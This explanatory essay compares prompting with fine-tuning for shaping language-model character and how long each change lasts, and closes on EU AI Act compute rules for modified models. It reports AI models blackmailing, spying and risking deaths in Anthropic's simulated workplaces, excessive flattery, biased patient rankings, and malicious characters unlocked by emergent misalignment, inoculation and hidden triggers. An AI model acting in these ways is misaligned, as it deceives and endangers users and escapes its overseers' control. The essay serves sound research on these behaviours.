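Researchers treat a model's values and character as propensities, and measure how often it gives reckless advice, flatters the user or ranks one patient above another. To do this, they ask the model ordinary questions many times, without requesting the behaviour, and count how often it appears. When they test an ability, they instead look for the prompt or training that produces the best score, and a few successes on hard problems can be enough to show that the model has it. The retailer's assistant could certainly write a fraudster's sales pitch if a novelist asked for one, but the retailer needs to know how often it writes one when a customer asks about vitamins.

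A language model learns from text by a huge number of authors, including doctors, novelists, fraudsters and angry forum users. Later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, much more probable than the others, but the model can still write in the other voices. The limits on teaching new skills through a prompt therefore matter less for values and character.

The Bayesian account of prompting applies to characters as well as tasks, because the context is evidence about who is writing. Suppose a model starts with a one-in-a-million prior that the writer is a reckless adviser, and a reckless adviser is five times as likely as a careful one to give each reckless answer in the context. Eight such answers multiply the odds by 5⁸, or about 390,000, and raise the probability that the adviser is reckless to 28%. Fine-tuning on reckless answers would raise the prior, so the character could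 appear with no examples in the context.

### Making a model express a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of methods. The researchers tried to make two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary requests. They used 500 concepts for each of four settings (two layers in each model). Another language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the researchers fine-tuned on 72 sample answers that contained the concept. They also tested activation steering, which changes the vectors inside a model while it generates text.

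A language model judged each answer on three scales, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it included the concept (c), how relevant it was to the request (r) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. An answer with 0 on any scale scores 0, so a model gets no credit for only repeating "Golden Gate Bridge".

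| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT, a small trained edit to the internal vectors | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | – | 0.68 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1, one trained vector per concept | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Adding the average difference between texts with and without the concept | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
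| Sparse autoencoder, a network that splits internal vectors into features | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Prompting was barely ahead on the smaller model and far ahead on the larger one. It led even though the researchers tuned the strength of each steering method separately for every concept and did nothing comparable for the prompts. The result for full fine-tuning is less certain because it covers only 20 concepts.

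Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that the comparison can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a reasonable objection when judging how well steering works. When comparing prompting with fine-tuning, this training is more of an explanation for prompting's success, because it makes short instructions so effective and nearly every model that companies use has had it. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA's score when their features have more accurate labels, but still fall short of prompting.

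Better training methods have since changed the ranking for small models. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, used pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without, to train the model to prefer the first. On Gemma-2-2B, this raised LoRA's score to 0.80, above prompting. But on the newer Gemma-3 models with 12 and 27 billion weights, prompting scored 1.49 and 1.55, compared with 1.23 and 1.27 for the best trained vector and less than 1 for LoRA.

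In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained a steering method to copy what prompts do inside the model. Tested on one set of concepts per model, it outscored prompting on both original models, by 0.871 to 0.731 on Gemma-2-2B and by 1.120 to 1.075 on Gemma-2-9B. They found that a prompt changes the internal vectors strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token. This agrees with Dherin and colleagues' proof that a prompt is equivalent to a different weight change for each token.

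Mentioning a bridge is a much narrower behaviour than a character trait. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench because many of its concepts are very specific and aren't organised by subject or level. Results on personality tests are more mixed. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) compared a new steering method with a one-sentence prompt on three models with 8 or 9 billion weights. Prompting still did best on AxBench concepts. On the "Big Five" personality traits, steering scored 83.1 out of 100 and prompting 75.2 on Llama-3.1-8B, while the two were almost equal on Qwen3-8B. Heyman and Vandeputte also tested three undesirable traits, labelled evil, sycophantic and hallucinating. At the same level of coherence, their method beat prompting clearly on Qwen2.5-7B (83.9 against 71.6) and by about one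 point on two Llama models.

A longer prompt might have closed some of these gaps. Both personality tests show that a short prompt doesn't always bring out a trait fully, but neither included a fine-tuned model, so they don't show whether fine-tuning would do better.

### Bad examples in training and in the context

Fine-tuning can change a model's character far beyond the subject of the training data. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reproduced the effect and extended it to incorrect answers in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect answers in all eight areas caused more misalignment than the insecure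 code, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports how often three models gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on bad advice about medicine, finance and sports. On 168 questions outside these subjects, with eight answers to each, the rates were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. Fine-tuning may have changed the models' propensities more widely than is apparent from these rates. In a separate test with ten pairs of good and bad answers, it made the bad answer more probable relative to the good one in nine pairs for each model.

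The effect does not always occur. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the same three kinds of advice but mixed in ordinary chat data. Of the six resulting models, only Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice became clearly misaligned, with 18% of its answers misaligned. According to the paper, the chat data suppressed the effect in the others.

Misalignment also varies from question to question within a single model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal vectors for a question before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This fits the idea that fine-tuning makes an existing character more probable instead of building a new one, though other explanations are possible.

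Afonin and colleagues (2025) then reported that narrow bad examples in the context can cause broad misalignment without any change to the weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, investigated what such a prompt has to contain. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial or sporting advice, either as demonstrations or as documents. In the demonstration form, each piece followed the question it answered, and the prompt ended with a new question in the same format. In the document form, the same eight pieces appeared as excerpts to consult.

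On 64 test questions, the model gave misaligned answers more often with demonstrations than with documents, by 30.0 percentage points for financial advice and 31.6 points for sports. The rate with documents stayed below 1%. The difference remained when Liu and colleagues kept only the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime. For example, the model with demonstrations advised a user who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off their existing social support.

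| | Fine-tuning | Examples in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bad examples | 6,000 in the original experiment | 8 |
| Misaligned answers to other questions | 27% to 35% in three models; 18% in one of six when training included chat data | About 30% in Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Models with no clear effect | Five of the six trained with added chat data | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5 and others |
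| What the effect depends on | The training data, including any prompts in them | Whether the context presents the examples as behaviour to continue |
| Without the examples in the context | The effect remains | The effect disappears |

The similar rates of around 30% are probably a coincidence, since the experiments used different models and questions. The difference in the number of examples is more informative. Eight examples in a prompt are enough to indicate which character is writing, at least for Gemini, whereas fine-tuning has to make that character more likely in every future conversation.

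To become misaligned, a model needs both harmful examples in its context and a reason to treat them as a pattern for its own replies. When Liu and colleagues labelled the question-and-answer pairs given to Gemini as negative examples or cases involving other people, the effect vanished. When they explicitly asked the model to continue in the style of the documents, misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68.0%. The same request had no such effect when the text was safe.

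Some of their results do not fit the simple Bayesian calculation, which predicts that more examples make the reckless character more probable. The financial examples affected Gemini most when there were two to eight of them, and the effect weakened in longer contexts as the model refused more often. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. Safety training seems to have taught these models to react to a run of harmful answers, in addition to lowering the prior of a harmful character. Yet fine-tuning on financial advice did change Qwen3-8B, even with chat data mixed in. Training may therefore be able to change some models that resist bad examples in the context, although no experiment here tried both methods on the same model with the same examples.

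### Inoculation prompting

The way a bad example is framed also matters during fine-tuning. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the examples. Afterwards, the models did not show broad misalignment when they had no system prompt or one that told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of code does cause broad misalignment, so the one-line prompt changed what the models learned about how to behave in general.

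The notation for prompts and weights makes the difference clearer. With x for the coding request, y for the insecure answer and c for the system prompt, ordinary fine-tuning raises

p(y | x, θ′)

while inoculation raises

p(y | c, x, θ′)

Inoculation probably works for two reasons. A model that has just read that it is evil already gives bad code a higher probability, so training has less to change. Whatever does change is also tied to c, which is missing in normal use. This makes inoculation the reverse of context distillation. *P^2O* found the same dependence on training prompts, though it was unwanted in those experiments.

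Inoculation lowers a model's propensity to misbehave by default, but the model still learns the behaviour. A system prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code" also did so to some degree, and even a prompt telling the model to write secure code could trigger it. Testing such a model without a system prompt would therefore reveal little wrong, and a software company could later trigger the trained behaviour with an instruction that looks harmless. Because the behaviour requires both the prompt and the weights, it is unclear which is at fault.

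### The same description in two places

A model can also react differently to the same text depending on who appears to have written it. Liu and colleagues asked Grok 4.1 to continue in the style of earlier bad answers. Up to 35.2% of its replies were misaligned when those answers appeared as its own previous messages, but fewer than 2% were when they appeared as the output of a software tool. Gemini followed the bad answers in both cases.

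Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, looked for such differences in ordinary descriptions of a user. They tested six models from 2024, one larger and one smaller from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 50 descriptions covering religion, politics, health, ethnicity and other protected characteristics. They put the description either in the system prompt ("You are talking to" a Christian, for instance) or in the user's message ("I am" a Christian). The models then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups.

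The researchers used a classifier to score how negative each text was. For each group described, they calculated the spread by subtracting the lowest score across all audiences from the highest. If texts about centrists scored from 0.1 for one audience to 0.7 for another, the spread would be 0.6. Moving the description of the user into the system prompt increased the average spread by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o. The increases were smaller for the three smaller models, with practically no difference for GPT-4o mini.

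For example, when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists serve to maintain economic inequality. When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists lack courage and conviction. When the identities were in the user's message instead, it described centrists similarly and neutrally to both users. Some models, especially smaller ones, took on the user's identity and began with phrases such as "As someone living with a chronic condition".

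In a second task, the models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as choosing who should receive an organ transplant. Neumann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, it is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. In one scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, B, C, D when the user's message said the user was Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt said so. Five of the six pairs are in the same order, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With the system prompt, the model also switched to imitating Black American speech.

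Across the scenarios, an explicit description of the user's identity changed the rankings more when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt only hinted at the identity through the user's tastes and habits, the larger models' rankings changed more if the hints were in the user's message.

The two prompts also differed in wording. The system prompt included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. A model that writes about centrists from a socialist point of view may simply be following that instruction, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from the system prompt's special status. A fairer test would put exactly the same sentences in both places. The experiment does show that two sentences a company might add to personalise a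 service, normally unseen by the customer, can change how a model describes other people.

### Instructions against harmful behaviour

If a prompt can produce bad behaviour, a prompt might also prevent it. Liu and colleagues tested this with user messages that got Gemini to continue in the style of harmful examples. Without a system prompt, between 40.0% and 56.2% of the answers were misaligned. When they added a system prompt telling the model to treat the examples as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in each of four tests were misaligned. They did not try attacks designed to get around this system prompt.

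Behaviour that comes from a model's situation may be harder to prevent. In 2025, Anthropic placed models from several companies in simulated workplaces, with a good deal of autonomy and obstacles to their goals. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces part of its report. At least some of the time, models from every major developer tested engaged in harmful behaviour, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to a person's death. Anthropic calls this agentic misalignment, and said at the time that it knew of no cases in real use.

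A description of a situation was enough to bring out the behaviour in these models, without any bad examples or special fine-tuning. Explicit instructions against such acts reduced them in Anthropic's tests but did not eliminate them. The contrast with Gemini may arise because the system prompt in Liu's experiment removed the cause of the misbehaviour by telling the model not to treat the examples as a pattern to follow, whereas an instruction not to blackmail anyone leaves the goal and the obstacle in place.

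For simpler prohibitions, a prompt can work better than an intervention inside the model. When Wu, Yu and colleagues told Gemma-3-27B to avoid a concept, it scored 1.26 out of 2 for doing so while still answering well, compared with 1.03 for the best trained vector. In a separate test with 20 rules, where users tried to talk the model out of its instructions, the trained vector did better, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.28 for the system prompt.

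## Does a prompted change last as well as a trained one?

A trained change usually holds up better than a prompted one when a user tries to undo it, but neither is permanent. A long conversation can shift trained behaviour, and later fine-tuning can erase it. How long a prompt's effect lasts also depends on training, because that is when a model learns how closely to follow a system prompt.

### Drift during a conversation

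*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early measurement of instruction drift, the gradual loss of a system prompt's effect. The researchers had two copies of a model, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy might have to reply in French and the other with lots of joy. In each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program, for example one that estimates how likely a text is to be French.

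In 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each copy followed its own system prompt less and less as the conversation went on. Each also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it had never seen, presumably by continuing the style of the messages in its context. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its system prompt.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model drifted because its attention to the system prompt declined. In LLaMA2-7B, the prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. Raising that share reduced the drift in their tests. However, *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found little improvement from the same technique on a newer model, so attention is probably only part of the explanation.

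Newer models still drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Robinette and colleagues in which several kinds of model followed instructions less well as conversations got longer. Models may still remember the instructions they break. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) asks models to restate their rules at the end of a conversation, and counts cases where a model recalls them with at least 80% accuracy but has broken one in its final proposal.

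Trained behaviour can also shift. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, tested the usual assistant manner that developers train into their models. They took the context of a real coding session at up to 12 points and asked 23 models unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. A model would typically say it had no preferences when the context held meaningless filler of the same length, but after the real session it might choose Python.

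A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how well it kept to the assistant manner. The real session lowered the score by at least 0.30 points for 17 of the 23 models. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5's score changed the most, by 1.20 points, and GPT-6's hardly changed.

Across 57 sessions, this shift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards, unlike the drift that Li and colleagues found, which built up. Shuffled or unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so having real work in the context seems to change the tone from the start. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in nearly every model. The size of the effect is uncertain, because five judge models disagreed even on whether the average change across the 57 sessions was positive or negative. Naming a favourite language is also a much smaller lapse than giving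 medical advice against instructions.

### Many rules and conflicting instructions

Mu and colleagues collected real system prompts from two platforms for custom chatbots and found an average of 5.1 rules per prompt. In one, the model plays a duck named Carlos, who may only quack and describe his actions. A test message for this prompt might be an order to speak English.

Models can fail to follow rules even when nobody challenges them. Mu and colleagues added between 1 and 20 if-then rules to the system prompt of an adventure game, with no conflicting requests and no long context. All five models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, coped reasonably well with a few rules, but their pass rates approached zero as the number increased. If a pass requires following every rule, part of this decline is to be expected, because a model that follows each of 20 rules 90% of the time,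 independently, follows all 20 only 12% of the time.

Unrelated material in the context also weakens a system prompt. The researchers inserted 5, 10 or 20 examples of other tasks, such as translation, and checked whether the model still followed its original rules. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B followed them less well as the number of examples grew when the examples appeared as a series of messages and replies, but not when they were all in one message. The model may treat earlier replies as its own and continue the pattern, much as Gemini did with reckless advice.

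o3-mini was much better than GPT-4o at finding the relevant rule among distractions, but it improved less on tests where the user contradicted the rules. A model that makes better use of long contexts therefore won't necessarily follow its system prompt when the user contradicts it.

Fine-tuning helped with both problems. Mu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on realistic system prompts with good replies, then on pairs of better and worse replies. The trained model outperformed GPT-4o mini on all their system-prompt tests. They also tested it on simple tasks in which a software tool's output contained malicious instructions. Training reduced the success rate of these attacks from 4.2% to zero, while the share of users' tasks that the model completed rose slightly, from 25% to 28%. A developer who controls the weights can make later prompts more durable.

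### Wording that should not matter

A prompt can also fail because of details that carry no meaning. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only the formatting of few-shot prompts and found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points in LLaMA-2-13B. The problem persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning. A format that worked well on one model was often not the best on another.

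That figure is an extreme case from an old model, but newer research still finds the problem. *The Wording Effect* (2026) rewrote test problems without changing the underlying question. Adding a persona or reordering paragraphs reduced accuracy more than replacing the people or objects in the problem, even though the first two changes didn't alter the content.

The type of training affects how sensitive a model is to its prompt. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made models less sensitive to irrelevant personas, such as being told to solve a mathematics problem as a carpenter. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation were more sensitive. But the reinforcement learning also made models worse at playing a persona when the user wanted one. Developers may therefore have to balance resisting accidental changes in a prompt against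 responding to deliberate ones.

### The same characters made in three ways

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) directly compared how well changes made by prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning last. They described 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and misaligned ones, each in about ten first-person statements. They then used each method to give each character to three small models.

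Their training had two stages. The first was a variant of context distillation. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered questions with the character's description in its system prompt, and the small model learned to prefer those answers to its own ordinary ones without the description in its prompt. In the second stage, the small model generated 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was then trained on them.

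To test how well a model keeps an assigned character, the researchers added one of eight instructions to each of 500 ordinary requests. One instruction told the model to ignore any role-play and answer in a way that felt true to its "real identity". A classifier then tried to identify from each reply which of 11 characters the model had been given. It did worst on prompted characters, because the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering worked much better than prompting on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Fine-tuning had the highest average score across the models.

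Another test measured whether a fine-tuned model would return to its character after an ordinary first reply. The original model answered a question, and the fine-tuned model then responded to "Tell me more". The table gives F1 scores, which combine two kinds of classification error and equal 1 when the classifier makes none. It also shows how often a judge found a fine-tuned model's replies more coherent than those of the same model when prompted or steered instead.

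| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character in the second reply, first training stage only (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Character in the second reply, both stages (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuned reply more coherent than prompted reply | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Fine-tuned reply more coherent than steered reply | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

The coherence results may be biased towards fine-tuning, because the judge was GLM 4.5 Air and the small models had learned to imitate its answers. For Gemma, the difference between fine-tuning and prompting was within the margin of error.

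The result of the persistence test also depends on what counts as success. Some of the eight instructions were to use a neutral style, and one was to answer as "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". If the prompted model complies and the fine-tuned model stays sarcastic, only the prompted model has followed a reasonable request from the user. The retailer would want its rule about medical questions to persist despite such requests, but probably not the assistant's tone.

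Fine-tuned characters can still break. *Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, one person's partial replication on Llama-3.1-8B, reports that hostile prompts broke the character 65% of the time before training and 35% afterwards.

### When a prompt and training pull in different directions

*Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous workshop draft, combined prompting and training on Qwen 2.5 7B. It gave a loving, sarcastic or misaligned system prompt to each of the loving, sarcastic and misaligned versions that Maiya and colleagues had trained. Training accounted for 78.5% of the variation in the scores and the prompt for 21.5%.

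Training explained 95.2% of the variation in how loving the model was, but only 42.6% in how misaligned it was. A loving prompt undid most of the misaligned training, while a misaligned prompt had little effect on the loving model. This is probably because the model's original training had already made it helpful and harmless, and the loving prompt pushed the model in the same direction. The experiment used one small model, and a developer with more data might well produce a misaligned character that is harder to remove.

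Larger-scale training can also make good behaviour more resistant to bad prompts. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, describes replacing 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with situations that reward traits such as honesty and caution. The researchers then gave the model prompts that encouraged good or bad medical advice, and compared it with a model that had received the same amount of ordinary training.

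| Prompt | Ordinary training | With training on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Encourages bad medical advice | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Encourages careful medical advice | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The scores are averages over five tests of health and mental health advice, where higher is better. The harmful prompt lowered the score by 0.251 in the ordinary model and by 0.119 in the trained one. The careful prompt raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the training hadn't simply made the model ignore prompts.

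### What fine-tuning erases and adds

Fine-tuning can disturb the results of earlier fine-tuning. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned models towards particular traits and measured how 24 traits changed. In Qwen3.5-9B, the unintended changes pointed back towards the base model, with a correlation of 0.88. One interpretation is that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the character that developers added after the initial training. For example, a retailer that fine-tunes a chat model on customer messages may unintentionally weaken its other traits.

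In *Side Effects of Character Training*, training on any of the ten other characters lowered the model's score for goodness. The model trained to be sarcastic scored higher for misalignment than the one trained to be misaligned. A sarcastic system prompt did not have this effect, although the draft describes prompts' side effects as somewhat stronger overall.

Maiya and colleagues report that their training had little effect on general abilities, except in the misaligned models. But in their own results, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% after training on the loving character, several times the margin of error. The same model's score on another test, WinoGrande, rose from 59.5% to 70.0%.

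Fine-tuning can also make a model less consistent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) asked models from four families the same questions repeatedly. The paper's measure of answer stability fell by 60% on average after harmless fine-tuning, and by 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code. After harmless fine-tuning, though, repeated answers usually differed by only one point on a rating scale.

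Some trained behaviour appears only under certain conditions. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that adopt a malicious character when their input contains a trigger from training. Such conditions can also be unintended. Maiya and colleagues trained their models on text in the form of conversations, so the characters may be weaker when the models use tools or write documents.

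A prompt can suppress unintended behaviour that a model learned from its training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched Claude models for such behaviour and found that Anthropic's published system prompts made failures much less frequent but did not eliminate them.

Good behaviour can partly survive harmful fine-tuning. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models to give bad medical advice, one of which they had already trained on beneficial traits. Scores on general alignment questions fell by only 0.07 in that model, compared with 0.46 in the comparison model. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, their scores fell by almost the same amount, 0.31 and 0.35 respectively. The comparison model had not gone through the same reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might also provide some of this protection.

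### How small failure rates add up

Suppose the retailer's assistant follows its rule about medical questions in 99% of turns. If the turns are independent, the probability that it gets through 100 turns without breaking the rule is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

At 99.9% per turn, the probability is about 0.90. The same arithmetic applies whether the rule comes from a prompt or from fine-tuning.

Turns in a real conversation are not independent. One customer may keep asking about dosages while another asks only about parcels. Once the assistant has broken the rule, its reply stays in the context as an example to continue. *Models Recall What They Violate* uses the term "lock-in" for drift that continues despite an attempt to correct it. Failures also cluster around certain kinds of question. Anthropic describes natural queries that make a model act out of character but are too rare for standard evaluations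 to catch. An assistant could pass thousands of tests and still fail almost every time a customer phrases a question in a particular way.

If failures cluster in a few conversations, many more conversations contain none. Suppose the assistant follows the rule in 99% of turns on average. In 100 conversations of 100 turns each, it would fail about 100 times. If the turns are independent, those failures would affect about 63 conversations. If the assistant instead breaks the rule in half the turns of 2% of conversations and never in the others, they would affect only two, with about 50 failures in each.

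Drift has the opposite effect. If the failure rate is 1% in the first turn and rises by 0.05 percentage points with each turn, it reaches only about 6% by turn 100, but the probability of a 100-turn conversation with no failures drops to about 3%. A test made up of single questions in fresh conversations would measure only the initial 1%. To estimate how long the rule lasts, the retailer would have to test whole conversations, including some with customers who persist.

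### Undoing a change

The retailer can restore the model's original behaviour for the next conversation by deleting its system prompt. In a conversation already in progress, the model may take longer to return to normal, because the conversation still contains replies it wrote under the old prompt.

A company can also withdraw a fine-tune quickly if it alone holds the weights and has kept the previous version. If the fine-tune is a separate LoRA, the company only has to remove it. Lambert gives two examples from OpenAI in *An Introduction to Character Training*. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI reversed it within days. In August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users about 24 hours later, after they protested.

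If the company hasn't kept the old weights, it has to train the model again, which is unlikely to restore it exactly. OpenAI found that a small amount of further fine-tuning, even on unrelated data, can reverse emergent misalignment. The bad behaviour may not be completely gone even if the model answers well after this repair, since inoculated models also behave well until a prompt brings it back.

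After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can release a corrected version, but anyone who has downloaded the old one can keep running it. Maiya and colleagues published most of their models openly but restricted access to the misaligned ones because of the risk of misuse. Publishing the weights also weakens both prompted and trained safeguards, because users can leave out a system prompt and fine-tune away a trained refusal.

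Prompts can also leak. Mu and colleagues built part of their dataset from public collections of system prompts that people had extracted from custom chatbots, and the chatbots' creators can't withdraw those copies either. But a copied prompt needs a model to run on, and if only one company holds that model's weights, the company can still block the prompt or train the model to respond differently.

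## How do laws and company safety rules treat a change of prompt?

Few of the rules mention prompts, so whether a new prompt creates new duties depends on what a rule measures. Rules based on training compute exempt all prompts and nearly all fine-tuning. A new prompt can trigger rules based on a system's purpose or behaviour as easily as new weights can. The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of rule.

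### Two tests in one law

The AI Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models from AI systems, the products that companies build with them. The retailer's assistant is a system made up of a model, a system prompt, a document store and the software that connects them. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A company that changes someone else's model or system can also become a provider.

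| | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| What has to change | The model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, to a significant degree | Compliance with the high-risk requirements, or the intended purpose |
| Yardstick | Compute used for the change, relative to the original training | What the provider foresaw in its first assessment |
| Can a prompt alone be enough? | Practically never | Yes |
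| Start date | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### One third of the training compute

The EU AI Act doesn't specify when changing a model makes a company its provider. The European Commission published its interpretation in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A company becomes the provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

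The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. For ordinary large transformers, the Commission accepts the estimate

training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Reading a token without training on it takes only about 2 × P operations, because training also has to work backwards through the network to find out how to change each weight.

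Suppose a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model with 100 billion weights. By the formula, the model was trained on 50 trillion tokens. A company that modifies the model becomes a provider once the modification uses 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Activity | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Fraction of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 50 trillion | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 |
| Smallest fine-tune that reaches the threshold | 17 trillion | 10²⁵ | 1 |
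| Fine-tuning on 700 million tokens | 700 million | 4 × 10²⁰ | 1/24,000 |
| Fine-tuning on 3 million tokens | 3 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 1/5,600,000 |
| Reading a 2,000-token prompt once | 2,000 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1/25,000,000,000 |

Three million tokens would be enough for the 6,000 examples that caused emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, if each were 500 tokens long. The row with 700 million tokens matches the largest amount of synthetic text that Han and colleagues used.

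If the fine-tuned model is the same size as the original, the number of weights cancels out, and a company reaches the threshold by training on a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given dataset takes more compute when the model is larger.

The compute used to read the prompt would reach the threshold after 25 billion requests, which would take the retailer almost 7,000 years at 10,000 requests a day. Even then, it wouldn't count, because the Act's recital on training compute covers activities meant to improve a model before deployment, and reading a prompt in normal use is not one of them.

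If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of a fixed value. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model. The first threshold would apply here, because the Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have the capabilities that create systemic risk. It is only a third of the threshold for a company that knows this model's training compute, but fine-tuning on 3 million tokens would still fall short of it by a factor of almost two million.

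### What the compute test leaves out

The Commission's rules for counting compute give different totals for methods that have much the same effect. If the retailer leaves its system prompt in the context, the total is zero. If it distils the prompt into the 100-billion-weight model to get the same behaviour, it has to count the training compute. Because this model has systemic risk, the retailer also has to count the compute used to generate the training replies, unless it publishes them. For 2 million tokens, the total would be about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

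It is less clear whether the compute used for automatic prompt optimisation counts. The process never updates the weights, but the Commission's general rule for models with systemic risk is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Counting it would make no practical difference, because running 7,000 attempts of 5,000 tokens each, roughly the largest search that Agrawal and colleagues ran with GEPA, would take about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on this model.

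The compute threshold is only an indication, so a modification could fall below it and still change a model significantly. The Commission's rules on modification call fine-tuning "one way" of modifying a model but don't list the others, and they don't mention system prompts or retrieval. There is only a weak argument that a prompt modifies a model if it makes the model much more dangerous. The model stays the same for everyone who doesn't use the prompt, and the Commission justifies its threshold by the amount of training data a modifier would have used.

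The European Commission describes the test more rigidly in its *General FAQ*, where modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a company that fine-tunes on a few million tokens is unlikely to count as a provider under this test.

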